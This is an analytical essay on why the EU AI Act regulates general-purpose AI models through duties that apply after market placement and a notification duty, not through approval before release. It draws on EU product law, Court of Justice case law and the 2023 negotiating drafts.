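# Why the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models after market placement rather than before

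## How EU product law works and where general-purpose AI models fit in it

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It covers AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which many such systems run. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a trigger that can arise before training begins. The Act does not require them to wait for the Commission's consent before training a model or releasing it across the EU.

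"Before" and "after" describe this arrangement imprecisely, because a developer's duties begin on one date, the regulator learns of the model on another, and the regulator may gain the power to compel the developer only later. Whether the regulator must consent to the release is a separate question.

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models after market placement in large part because of the kind of law it is. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart" because it treats AI systems as products that common European rules must make safe. Under EU product law's established approach to safety, most goods do not need a public authority's approval before sale.

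### The New Legislative Framework

The method grew out of a 1979 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The Court held that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely through all the others. A state may keep it out only for a legitimate public reason and by proportionate means. According to the European Commission's manual, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the judgment changed how the EU wrote product law. If only a breach of "essential requirements" could justify a ban, EU legislation needed to contain only those requirements. In May 1985 the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted a "New Approach" based on this reasoning. About 27 directives followed, compared with about 700 of the traditional kind, but each covered a broad class of hazards and so applied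 to whole industries.

In 2008 the EU rebuilt the method as the New Legislative Framework, which now rests on three acts:

- Decision No 768/2008/EC is a template. It contains standard definitions, duties and assessment procedures for legislators to copy into each new product law. It has no direct legal force: the Parliament, the Council and the Commission made a political commitment to use it and to justify any departure.
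- Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 governs accreditation, the system by which national bodies vouch for the competence of testers and certifiers. It also fixes the meaning of the CE marking, the two letters found on everything from phone chargers to teddy bears.
- Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, which is the checking of products that are already on sale. It took that subject over from Regulation 765/2008 in July 2021 and applies to 70 EU product laws.

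The European Commission regards market surveillance as the most important change that the framework made. Product law had until then dealt mainly with the requirements a product must meet when it reaches the market. Since 2008 it has put equal weight on enforcement over the product's whole life. (The Blue Guide itself binds nobody, as the accountancy body ICAEW (2022) points out, but it is key to interpreting the rules.)

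### One toy, from design to recall

Suppose a company designs a toy train. EU toy law sets essential requirements, which are results the train must achieve. For instance, its parts must not be a choking hazard for small children. The law leaves the choice of screws and plastics to the company.

Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. If the company builds the train to those standards, it gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must accept that the train meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. The standards are voluntary, so a company may use its own specifications instead. It must then prove that they meet the legal requirements, which the European Commission notes more often than not involves an outside assessor.

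The company must next carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the law. Legislators choose the assessment procedures for each sector from a set of "modules" in the framework, according to how severe the risks are and how complex the technology is. The modules range in strictness from the manufacturer checking its own production to an independent body examining the design and the manufacturer's whole quality system. These independent assessors are usually called notified bodies because national authorities notify them to the Commission. This is unrelated to the notification that AI developers send. A notified body works for the manufacturer under contract and is not the regulator.

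After the assessment, the company draws up a declaration of conformity. The European Union Agency for Railways' *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)* describes this as a document that identifies the product and its maker and states that the product meets all the applicable EU requirements. A named person at the company, or at its representative, signs the declaration. The company then puts the CE marking on the train and ships it to the shops, usually without any official having seen the train.

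Once the train is on the market, a national market surveillance authority can take one off a shelf, have a laboratory test it and ask for the technical file behind the declaration. If the train proves dangerous, the authority can order a withdrawal, which stops trains still in warehouses and shops from reaching buyers, or a recall, which brings back trains that families already own. It also enters an alert in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid warning system, so that authorities in other countries can act too. Throughout, the authority judges the train by the law as it stood when the company first put it on the market.

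Such a system depends on how many products authorities check, and the figures are modest. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Safety Gate carried 4,671 alerts about dangerous products in 2025, 13 per cent more than in 2024. Toys made up 16 per cent of them, second to cosmetics. Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. Of these, 55 per cent broke the rules, and laboratory tests put the rate of dangerous products at 84 per cent. Inspectors chose these products because they expected problems, so the percentages do not represent toys in general. The rise in alerts may reflect more vigilance as well as more danger. Still, the Commission's annual report on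 the single market calls market surveillance "insufficient".

The remedy under discussion is more enforcement after products arrive. In September 2026, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee to fund market surveillance and centralise enforcement.

### Placing on the market, models and systems

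The key legal moment for the toy train is its first supply to the EU market, and the AI Act uses the same moment for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model, in the course of a commercial activity, "for distribution or use on the Union market". The supply can be paid or free, so a company that gives its model away can still be making it available. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. The provider is whoever develops the system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.

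The Act treats AI systems and models separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside it. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the neural network that composes the replies, while the system also includes the website, the filters and the memory of past conversations. One company often supplies both. A different company may also build the model into a tool for hospitals or banks, and the Act calls that company a downstream provider.

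The Act regulates only one kind of AI model, the general-purpose model. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many different systems. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exception is hard to reconcile with a notification duty that can arise before training, and it matters most for models that developers never release.

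The Act classifies a smaller group of general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. This means risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those at least equal to the capabilities of the most advanced models, where the effects are significant for the EU market and can spread at scale through everything built on the model. The European Commission's Q&A on the Act gives as examples help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, in addition to meeting the documentation and copyright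 duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

### How much of the framework reaches models

Formally, the whole AI Act belongs to the same family of EU law as the rules on toys and machinery. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists it as one of thirty laws that follow the 2008 template or are based on it. But the template fits one group of products the Act covers closely and another hardly at all.

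EU product law closely fits high-risk AI systems, which are those that serve as safety components in regulated products and those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Their path to market resembles the toy train's. Before placing such a system on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sometimes with an independent body, and must repeat the assessment if it later substantially changes the system or its purpose. Once European standards exist, systems that meet them will be presumed to conform. Recital 9 in the Act's preamble (reproduced in Smuha) expressly ties the rules for high-risk systems to the three acts of the framework but does not mention models.

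The AI Act's definitions treat AI systems and general-purpose models differently. In the European Commission's published text of Article 3, "placing on the market" and "making available" cover both, but "conformity assessment" applies only to high-risk AI systems, and "CE marking", "withdrawal" and "recall" apply only to AI systems. A general-purpose model therefore reaches the market without a conformity assessment in the Act's sense or a CE marking. In that narrow respect it goes through fewer formal steps than a toy, although its provider has other duties to meet before release.

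Some parts of the framework also apply to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission expects that providers who comply with a suitable harmonised standard for models will eventually receive a presumption of conformity. Until then, providers can rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that independent experts drafted with nearly a thousand participants, or show by other adequate means that they comply.

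General-purpose AI models fit poorly into EU product law partly because it sorts goods by what they are for. The European Commission explains that an AI system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, in line with existing product safety legislation, and a general-purpose model by definition has no single purpose to assess. Models also sit uneasily with the older conditions for the New Approach. The Commission's Blue Guide restricts the method to cases where legislators can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough for common requirements, and where the hazards suit standardisation. Toy trains meet these conditions easily, but it is much harder to write a standard for the ways in which a model might help someone attack a power grid. Standards bodies have struggled even with the more bounded task of writing standards for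 high-risk systems, and missed the Commission's deadline of August 2025. The framework may still suit models, but legislators had no existing set of known requirements against which models could be assessed before sale, as products usually are.

The timing of checks is another difficulty, even for physical goods. Ashton reports that a 2022 evaluation of the framework found it focused on the moment when a product first reaches the market, although repair and recycling can change a product afterwards and may call for new checks. This weakness is likely to show sooner with AI models, because developers routinely alter them after release.

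### Who enforces the rules, and from when

Each member state has its own market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for toys, machines and most AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models at EU level, along with a limited set of AI systems. The Act gives the Office no separate legal personality and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so a decision against a model provider is a Commission decision.

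Unlike ordinary product law, the AI Act has a central enforcer for general-purpose AI models, though this difference may be temporary. According to Ashton, France has called for an EU-level market surveillance authority for goods, and the industry associations BusinessEurope and Orgalim support the idea as long as the new body does not duplicate national work.

The Act came into application in stages, and four dates matter for models:

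- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force. Providers of general-purpose models had no duties under it yet.
- 2 August 2025: those duties began to apply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced two weeks beforehand. The duty to notify was among them.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the rules against model providers began. For the year in between, providers had duties that the Commission could not back with fines.
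- 2 August 2027: providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must have brought them into line.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). These systems, which are regulated much like toy trains, will therefore face their pre-sale assessment well after the start of the rules for general-purpose models, which contain no such assessment.

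### Four kinds of control

People who call a law "ex ante", or say it regulates "before the fact", may mean any of four things. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Kind of control | What the producer must do | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to meet before release | Satisfy a requirement, such as a test, an assessment or a document | The producer may release once it has met the duty |
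| Duty to notify | Give the authority specified information by a deadline | The producer may release |
| Waiting period | Notify, then hold the product back for a set time | The producer may release when the time runs out |
| Pre-market approval | Apply, and obtain a yes | The producer may not release |

The manufacturer must complete the toy train's conformity assessment before releasing the toy. Where the law requires a certificate from a notified body, a refusal blocks the sale. Even then, the assessment is a duty on the manufacturer and not an application for official approval, because the manufacturer engages the notified body and no public authority has to agree to the sale.

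EU law already uses waiting periods, including one that protects the single market from national rules. A government that drafts a new technical rule must send the draft to the European Commission. The Commission's Blue Guide explains that the government may not then adopt the rule for three months. If the Commission or another member state objects, the government must wait another three months, and if an EU proposal in the same field is pending, the standstill lasts twelve months. Urgent measures to protect health or safety are exempt. The same mechanism would work for a company with a new product. The company would give notice and wait, and others could object before anything irreversible happened.

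The AI Act also requires approval for some activities, but not for releasing a model. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must submit a plan to a market surveillance authority for approval. The European Commission explains that the plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days, so this requirement can work like a waiting period. Police use of live facial recognition in public places, where national law permits it, needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and a lack of response does not count as authorisation. In urgent cases the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must delete everything they gathered. Outside the Act, EU law requires approval before sale for some whole classes of product, of which medicines are the best known.

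A provider whose model carries systemic risk has duties of the first two kinds in the table, some to meet before release and one to notify. The Act does not require a waiting period or approval before the provider releases the model.

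## Does EU product law rule out approval before release?

The standard explanation for the missing approval step runs as follows:

1. The AI Act is internal-market legislation about products. It rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.
2. Legislation of this kind makes the producer responsible for safety and has public authorities check products once they are on sale.
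3. So general-purpose AI models need no approval before release.

The first premise is right. The second is a fair description of the New Legislative Framework but a poor one of EU product law as a whole, because several EU regimes require approval before sale.

### What Article 114 allows

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power in the treaties, a rule that Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call the "principle of conferral". Article 114, one of the broadest of these powers, lets the Parliament and the Council bring national laws closer together so that the single market works. The AI Act cites both Article 114 and Article 16, which covers personal data, but its preamble, which Smuha reproduces, ties Article 16 to a few rules on police use of biometrics and on predicting crime. The rules on models therefore rest on Article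 114. The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) cites only Article 114.

Article 114 authorises "measures for the approximation" of national laws but does not specify who should check a product, or when. In 2005, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether such measures could include an approval procedure. The case concerned smoke flavourings, which are made from condensed wood smoke and added to food to give it a smoked taste.

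The law in dispute, *Regulation (EC) No 2065/2003 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), requires a safety assessment and an authorisation before anyone sells such a flavouring. A producer applies through a national authority. The European Food Safety Authority has six months to give an opinion, and the Commission then has three months to prepare a draft decision. An authorisation lasts ten years and is valid throughout the EU.

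The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the regulation. It argued that Article 95 of the old treaty, now Article 114, allowed the EU to harmonise national laws but not to set up a central approval procedure. In its view, a harmonising regulation could achieve only what identical national laws could also have achieved, and no single country could have created an EU-wide procedure. The Court rejected this argument in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005). It held that legislators may choose the harmonisation technique under the article, particularly in complex fields that call for scientific analysis, subject to two conditions. The legislation must contain the essential elements of the scheme, and the procedure must lead to real harmonisation, with detailed rules for each stage and precise limits on the Commission's decisions.

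The judgment removes the objection in principle to an approval scheme under Article 114, but it would not protect every scheme for AI models. The smoke flavourings regulation set conditions for the wood, the maximum combustion temperature and the chemical composition of the condensate, and the European Court of Justice relied on that detail when it found that the regulation contained the essential elements. A law that only told the Commission to approve "safe" models would be easier to challenge. Any scheme would also have to respect the general principles of EU law, including proportionality.

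### From machines to medicines

Smoke flavourings are a small market, but the same variety appears in much larger industries. Some of the laws below cite Article 114 by its old number.

| Product | What must happen before sale | Treaty basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most machinery | The manufacturer assesses its own product | Article 114 |
| Higher-risk medical devices | A notified body issues a certificate | Articles 114 and 168 (public health) |
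| Cars | A national authority approves the type of vehicle | Article 114 |
| Smoke flavourings | The Commission authorises the product | Article 114 |
| Medicines | The Commission or a national authority grants a marketing authorisation | Article 114, joined by Article 168 for the EU-level procedure |

Machinery fits the second premise well. A company that makes packaging machines can usually check its own design, sign the declaration of conformity and start selling. But a pacemaker manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, and a car manufacturer needs approval for each new type of vehicle from a public authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A medicine needs a marketing authorisation, which for a new cancer drug is granted by the Commission itself, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

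A pacemaker needs a certificate from a private assessor, and a cancer drug needs a Commission decision. Both requirements rest on the same two treaty articles, so the legal basis cannot explain the difference. EU law can require approval without relying on the public health article. Cars and smoke flavourings need approval under laws that do not cite it, and the 2001 directive on medicines that national authorities approve cites only the old Article 95.

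Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) drew this distinction in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, when the Act was still a proposal. Under the New Legislative Framework, the manufacturer carries out the controls before sale, whereas for medicines a public authority is involved. They also pointed out that the Act divides its list of related product laws into two sections. Section A contains laws in the New Approach style, while Section B contains older-style laws, such as the one on cars, with more detailed requirements and a stronger role for public bodies.

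The AI Act leaves those older regimes in place. According to the preamble of Regulation 2026/1744, when an AI system is part of a Section B product, the sector's own law governs it almost entirely and will in time incorporate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AI that works as a safety component in a car therefore goes through an approval procedure before it reaches the road.

The Act's own procedures contain a smaller exception. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that, for certain biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the draft gave the notified body's job to a public body, in practice usually a data protection authority. They rightly called this unusual for this kind of law, but the final Act kept it. Legislators therefore gave a public authority a role before market placement even within the framework's own form of assessment.

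Product law does explain why approval before release was not the default. The EU institutions were politically committed to the 2008 template, so anyone who wanted approval for models had to make a case for it. Legislators have successfully made that case for other products when they thought the danger was serious enough.

### Where the model rules leave the framework

Another weakness of the product-law explanation is that general-purpose models don't go through even that law's ordinary checks before sale. Kaminski and Selbst describe conformity assessment as the Act's central framework but observe that it "just doesn't apply" to these models, so no notified body examines them.

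High-risk AI systems must be assessed before release, some of them by an outside assessor called a notified body. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarised the draft rules as requiring outside assessment of biometric identification systems and generally letting other providers assess their own. The final Act broadly keeps that pattern, while AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. Kaminski and Selbst see a bias in the result, since systems that endanger physical safety face outside assessors and systems that endanger fundamental rights are mostly self-certified.

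Even products do not always need an outside assessor, because some sectoral laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may still do this, but only if it has followed standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. That option is less useful for now because the standards are late.

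*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) nevertheless treats the Act as a module within the New Legislative Framework. One of its reasons is Article 74(1), which extends the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance regulation to AI systems. This is good evidence that the Act's rules on AI systems belong to the framework, but the provision does not extend the word to models, whose providers the Commission supervises under separate powers.

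The rules for models keep a few elements of the framework. Kaminski and Selbst find it odd that Articles 40 and 41 offer a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI when the law never requires such AI to be "in conformity". This is less odd if the presumption applies to the provider's duties, such as keeping documentation, which is how the Commission understands it. A provider can then use a standard to show that it has met those duties, without anyone assessing the model before release.

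For general-purpose AI models, the legislators replaced the product framework's main check before sale, which toys must face, with other duties. If the framework had determined how models were treated, one would expect them to face at least that check. The legislators were evidently free to depart from the framework, and they could also have moved towards requiring approval.

### Product law or platform law?

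The rules for general-purpose models are in Chapter V of the Act, and scholars disagree about what kind of law that chapter is. The main alternative to product law as a model for the chapter is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It places its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates by their number of monthly users and supervises. Their operators must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, take measures against those risks and undergo outside audits.

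In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) argues that the DSA and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk form a single regulatory approach, different from other risk-based law in the EU. Each law picks out a small group of companies whose services or models serve as infrastructure for much of society, and requires them to manage risks to society as well as to individual users. The companies decide which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. Some of the interests at stake, such as public security, have no settled legal meaning and are politically contested, which Palumbo considers unprecedented in EU law.

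The AI Act's preamble gives him some support. Under it, a company that builds a model into a very large platform and meets the DSA's duties on systemic risk is presumed to have met the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Kaminski and Selbst separate Chapter V from the Act's product-safety core, calling the Act's approach to general-purpose AI an "afterthought", but they do not classify the chapter as platform law.

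On the other side, Smuha regards the Act as fundamentally product safety legislation. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call it a hybrid that focuses largely on product safety and standardisation. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the differences between the two traditions. These descriptions cover the whole Act, which is mostly about AI systems, so they are weaker evidence about Chapter V than they seem.

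The way the Act selects its targets is better evidence for the product reading. Karathanasis notes in *AI Act and DSA* that the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and its spread through the products built on it, while the DSA covers risks that arise on platforms. Palumbo accepts that this difference is significant, because a model with very few customers can carry systemic risk under the AI Act. Judging a model by what it can do, regardless of who uses it, is closer to how product regulators think. Chapter V also applies to the provider that places a model on the market, the party product law usually holds responsible.

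The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models are probably best described as a mixture of product law and rules like those in the Digital Services Act (DSA). The concepts of "provider" and "placing on the market" come from product law, as does the role for standards. Designation, the concept of systemic risk and direct supervision by the Commission resemble the DSA.

Classing Chapter V of the AI Act as platform law does not settle the question of approval. The DSA does not require approval before a platform launches, and its special duties start late, because the Commission can designate a service only once it has a very large audience. The AI Act's duty to notify, however, can arise before a model even exists. The classification therefore does not explain why the EU wanted to be notified of models so early, or why it did not also seek the power to refuse them.

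### A product with no intended purpose

A more practical obstacle to putting models through conformity assessment is that the procedure depends on a product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it. For a program that ranks job applicants, for example, the assessor relies on that purpose to decide what data to test it on, which mistakes matter most and what a human supervisor must be able to see.

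Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Commission built its 2021 proposal around purpose. The proposal regulated applications but not the underlying models, so a tool for screening job applicants would have strict obligations and a spam filter would not. The EU still relies on purpose for AI systems. Under the 2026 amendments, whether a component fulfils a safety function, and so may count as a "safety component", depends largely on the purpose its provider has chosen for it.

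Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, objected that developers had been producing more and more systems with no intended purpose in the years before the proposal. Their subtitle compares the drafters' task to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already trying to limit their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use. Such an exclusion can change a system's legal classification without changing the capabilities of the underlying model.

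A conformity assessment of the existing kind would therefore work badly for a general-purpose model. An assessor would have to test the model for recruitment, medical advice, programming and many other uses, including some the provider had never considered. Even if the model passed many tests, the assessor would learn little about how it would perform in the next use someone found.

The lack of a specific intended purpose is a weak objection to approval as such. An authority would struggle to judge whether a general-purpose model is fit for its purpose, but it could still test, for example, whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon and whether the safeguards against this hold up under attack. Chapter V already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. An authority could in principle review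 that work before release.

The familiar approval regimes are less useful models for such a scheme than they first appear. A medicines regulator approves a drug for particular illnesses, using evidence from patients who have them. An authorisation for a smoke flavouring can set conditions of use, and a car is for driving on the road. In each case the authority knows roughly what people will do with the product, so the medicines comparison has the same problem as conformity assessment.

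Chemicals law comes closer. Under REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it. The duty depends on quantity, much as the presumption about AI models depends on training compute, although the company must also describe the uses it knows of. After submitting the file, the company waits three weeks and may then start making or importing the substance if the European Chemicals Agency has not objected. During those weeks the agency checks only that the file is complete. REACH rests on the old Article 95, so EU law already has a waiting period, though a very mild one, for things with many possible uses.

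To approve or refuse models, an authority would need a test for what counts as failing, as well as a complete file. Setting that test is harder than the problem of purpose. Palumbo finds no unified theory of how digital technologies threaten social systems, and concludes that legislators and companies cannot yet adequately formalise systemic risk. The judgment on smoke flavourings makes this a legal difficulty too, since legislators would have to put the essential elements of the test in the law itself.

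How much this counts against approval depends on what the authority would be approving. Much of Palumbo's criticism concerns values such as democracy and civic discourse, which have no agreed measure of harm. Evaluators can at least define and try to measure help with making a weapon, even if they disagree about how much help is too much. An approval scheme for a few severe capabilities would be much easier to draft than one for everything the Act calls systemic risk.

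### The Commission's new role before sale

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the Commission a role in checks before sale, but only for certain AI systems. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, and AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

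The exceptions are wide. They include AI related to products under the EU's listed product laws, such as machinery and medical devices, as well as high-risk systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They can also include systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Under a new paragraph, 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for assessing high-risk systems in its charge before they go on the market, if they need an outside conformity assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider pays that body directly. The assessment must verify that the system meets the Act's requirements and may go on sale.

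Few systems will take this route. It does not cover regulated products, and among the Act's other high-risk uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body. Even then, a provider that has fully applied suitable harmonised standards may assess its own system. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for these systems, among others.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a system that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces. If no harmonised standards cover the system, the company must apply to the Commission for an outside assessment, and it may not sell the system until that assessment is complete. This is very close to approval before sale, because the company cannot sell if the authority doesn't respond. Yet the company may release the underlying model across the EU without asking anyone, even if the model could do far more damage than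 the system.

The new paragraph mostly changes who commissions the assessment. A competitor that built the same system on someone else's model would need the same kind of assessment, but would hire a notified body itself. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 explains the arrangement as a way to give these systems access to the market, and the Commission gains no general power to refuse a system that meets the requirements.

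The Parliament and the Council made the Commission responsible for assessing certain AI systems before sale, in a law that rests on Article 114 alone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that product law keeps the Commission out until a product is on sale. The systems are built by companies whose models the Commission already supervised, but the law added no such assessment for the models themselves. Adding one would have required more than rewording Article 75, because national authorities designate notified bodies under the Act for particular types of AI system, and the Act contains no technical requirements against which such a body could pass or fail a model.

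## How the legislators settled on notification without approval

EU law would have allowed an approval step, so the negotiations must explain its absence. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on it in December 2023. In that time, none of the three formally proposed a licence or a waiting period for general-purpose models. They argued instead about whether such models should face binding rules and who should test them before release.

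### From no model rules to two rival drafts

The Commission's proposal covered AI systems but not the models they are built on. In its impact assessment, the study that accompanies a major EU proposal, the Commission compared four main options: a voluntary label, separate measures for each sector, a general law with duties for high-risk systems, and a general law with duties for all systems. It chose the third and added voluntary codes of conduct for all other systems. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, it preferred to have providers do the checks before sale themselves, because the industry was innovating quickly and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop.

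The Council, whose presidency passes to a different member state every six months, added general-purpose AI to the text. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that one draft applied certain duties to general-purpose AI that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

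The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Under its new Article 4b, the Commission would later have adapted the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. Providers would have carried out the conformity assessment themselves, but they could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses. This was the closest general-purpose AI came to the check that product law ordinarily requires before sale.

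Smuha says the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted the EU to add duties for model providers. That explains the Parliament's text better than the Council's, because the national governments had been negotiating their article for months and adopted it within days of the launch.

The Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. Article 28b of that position covered "foundation models", large models that can be adapted to many tasks, regardless of the risk category of their eventual use. Before releasing one, a provider would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, test the model during development, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. The article mentioned involving independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so outside testing was not compulsory. Providers would also have been able to register a model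 without an authority's approval.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended to a US Senate committee that an agency license the most capable models. The European Parliament's text a month later included no licensing requirement.

### Outside testing, proposed and then dropped

The institutions reconciled their texts in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023. Its presidency set out possible compromises on models in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the other governments dated 17 October. (The Council gave several notes this title, so it is easier to tell them apart by date.)

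The October note went further on testing than either institution's position. Before releasing a "very capable" foundation model, a provider would have had to arrange outside red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The AI Office, which did not yet exist, would vet the testers and receive their results. The presidency based this scheme on the Digital Services Act's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. After release, independent auditors would regularly check that the provider was meeting its duties, and the Office could suspend a model "as a last resort".

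The presidency suggested requiring providers to submit the testers' findings and reduce the risks. A provider could then have released the model on its own judgment, without waiting for the Office to approve the results or respond.

The negotiators were familiar with stronger controls, because the same note contained two for trials of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, such as a trial of recruitment software on actual applicants. The Council's 2022 position had set a waiting period, allowing a trial to begin if the national authority did not object within 30 days. The presidency now proposed requiring the authority's approval, which would be assumed if the authority did not respond within 45 days. For the most capable models, the presidency proposed testing and notification.

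The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on models. On 7 November, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate providers, obtain access to their models, order compliance and impose sanctions. For "high-impact" models, it now envisaged adversarial testing by internal teams or qualified outside ones. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed any stricter rules for a top tier of models.

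### The three-country paper

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described as a call to review the whole approach to foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), based on a copy of the paper, reported that the three governments opposed statutory regulation of these models and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce model cards, short documents describing a model. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv (2023).

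The governments mainly argued that the Act covers the uses of AI and "not the technology as such", because the risks come from how people apply it, according to a Reuters report that TechInformed quoted. The Commission's 2021 proposal followed the same logic. This reasoning works well for a recruitment tool, whose dangers depend on what an employer does with it, but it is less convincing for a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack, because the developer may be the only company able to find and remove that ability before others build on the model.

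Ten days after the paper, the presidency circulated a full draft, the Council of the EU's note of 28 November. It no longer included the vetted outside testers. The presidency described the provisions as containing "only very limited obligations". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They could show compliance by following a code of practice.

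The order of events suggests that the Act lost its outside-testing duty because the three governments resisted it. This isn't proof, because the presidency was consulting all the governments throughout these weeks and had already begun to accept internal testing on 7 November.

### The notification article, draft by draft

The duty to notify survived all of this, and became more demanding about timing as the drafting went on.

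| Text | What triggers the duty | When the provider must notify |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | Training compute reaches a threshold, with no figure yet | No deadline |
| Presidency note, 28 November 2023 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 operations; or wide reach, presumed from 10,000 business users in the EU | Within two weeks after the model meets either requirement |
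| Later draft, Article 52b | High-impact capabilities only | Within two weeks after the model meets the requirement, or after "it becomes known" that it will |
| Final Act, Article 52(1) | High-impact capabilities only, presumed above 10^25 operations | As in the later draft |

In October the presidency presented notification mainly as a way to classify models. Nobody could yet measure or predict capabilities reliably, so the law would presume that a model above a compute threshold was very capable. The provider would notify the Office and could argue in the same notification that the presumption was wrong. The Office could also classify a model below the threshold, for instance after scientists raised concerns.

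The November draft added the two-week deadline, but the two weeks began only when a model met the requirement. A company planning a very large training run would not have had to tell anyone until the run had passed the threshold.

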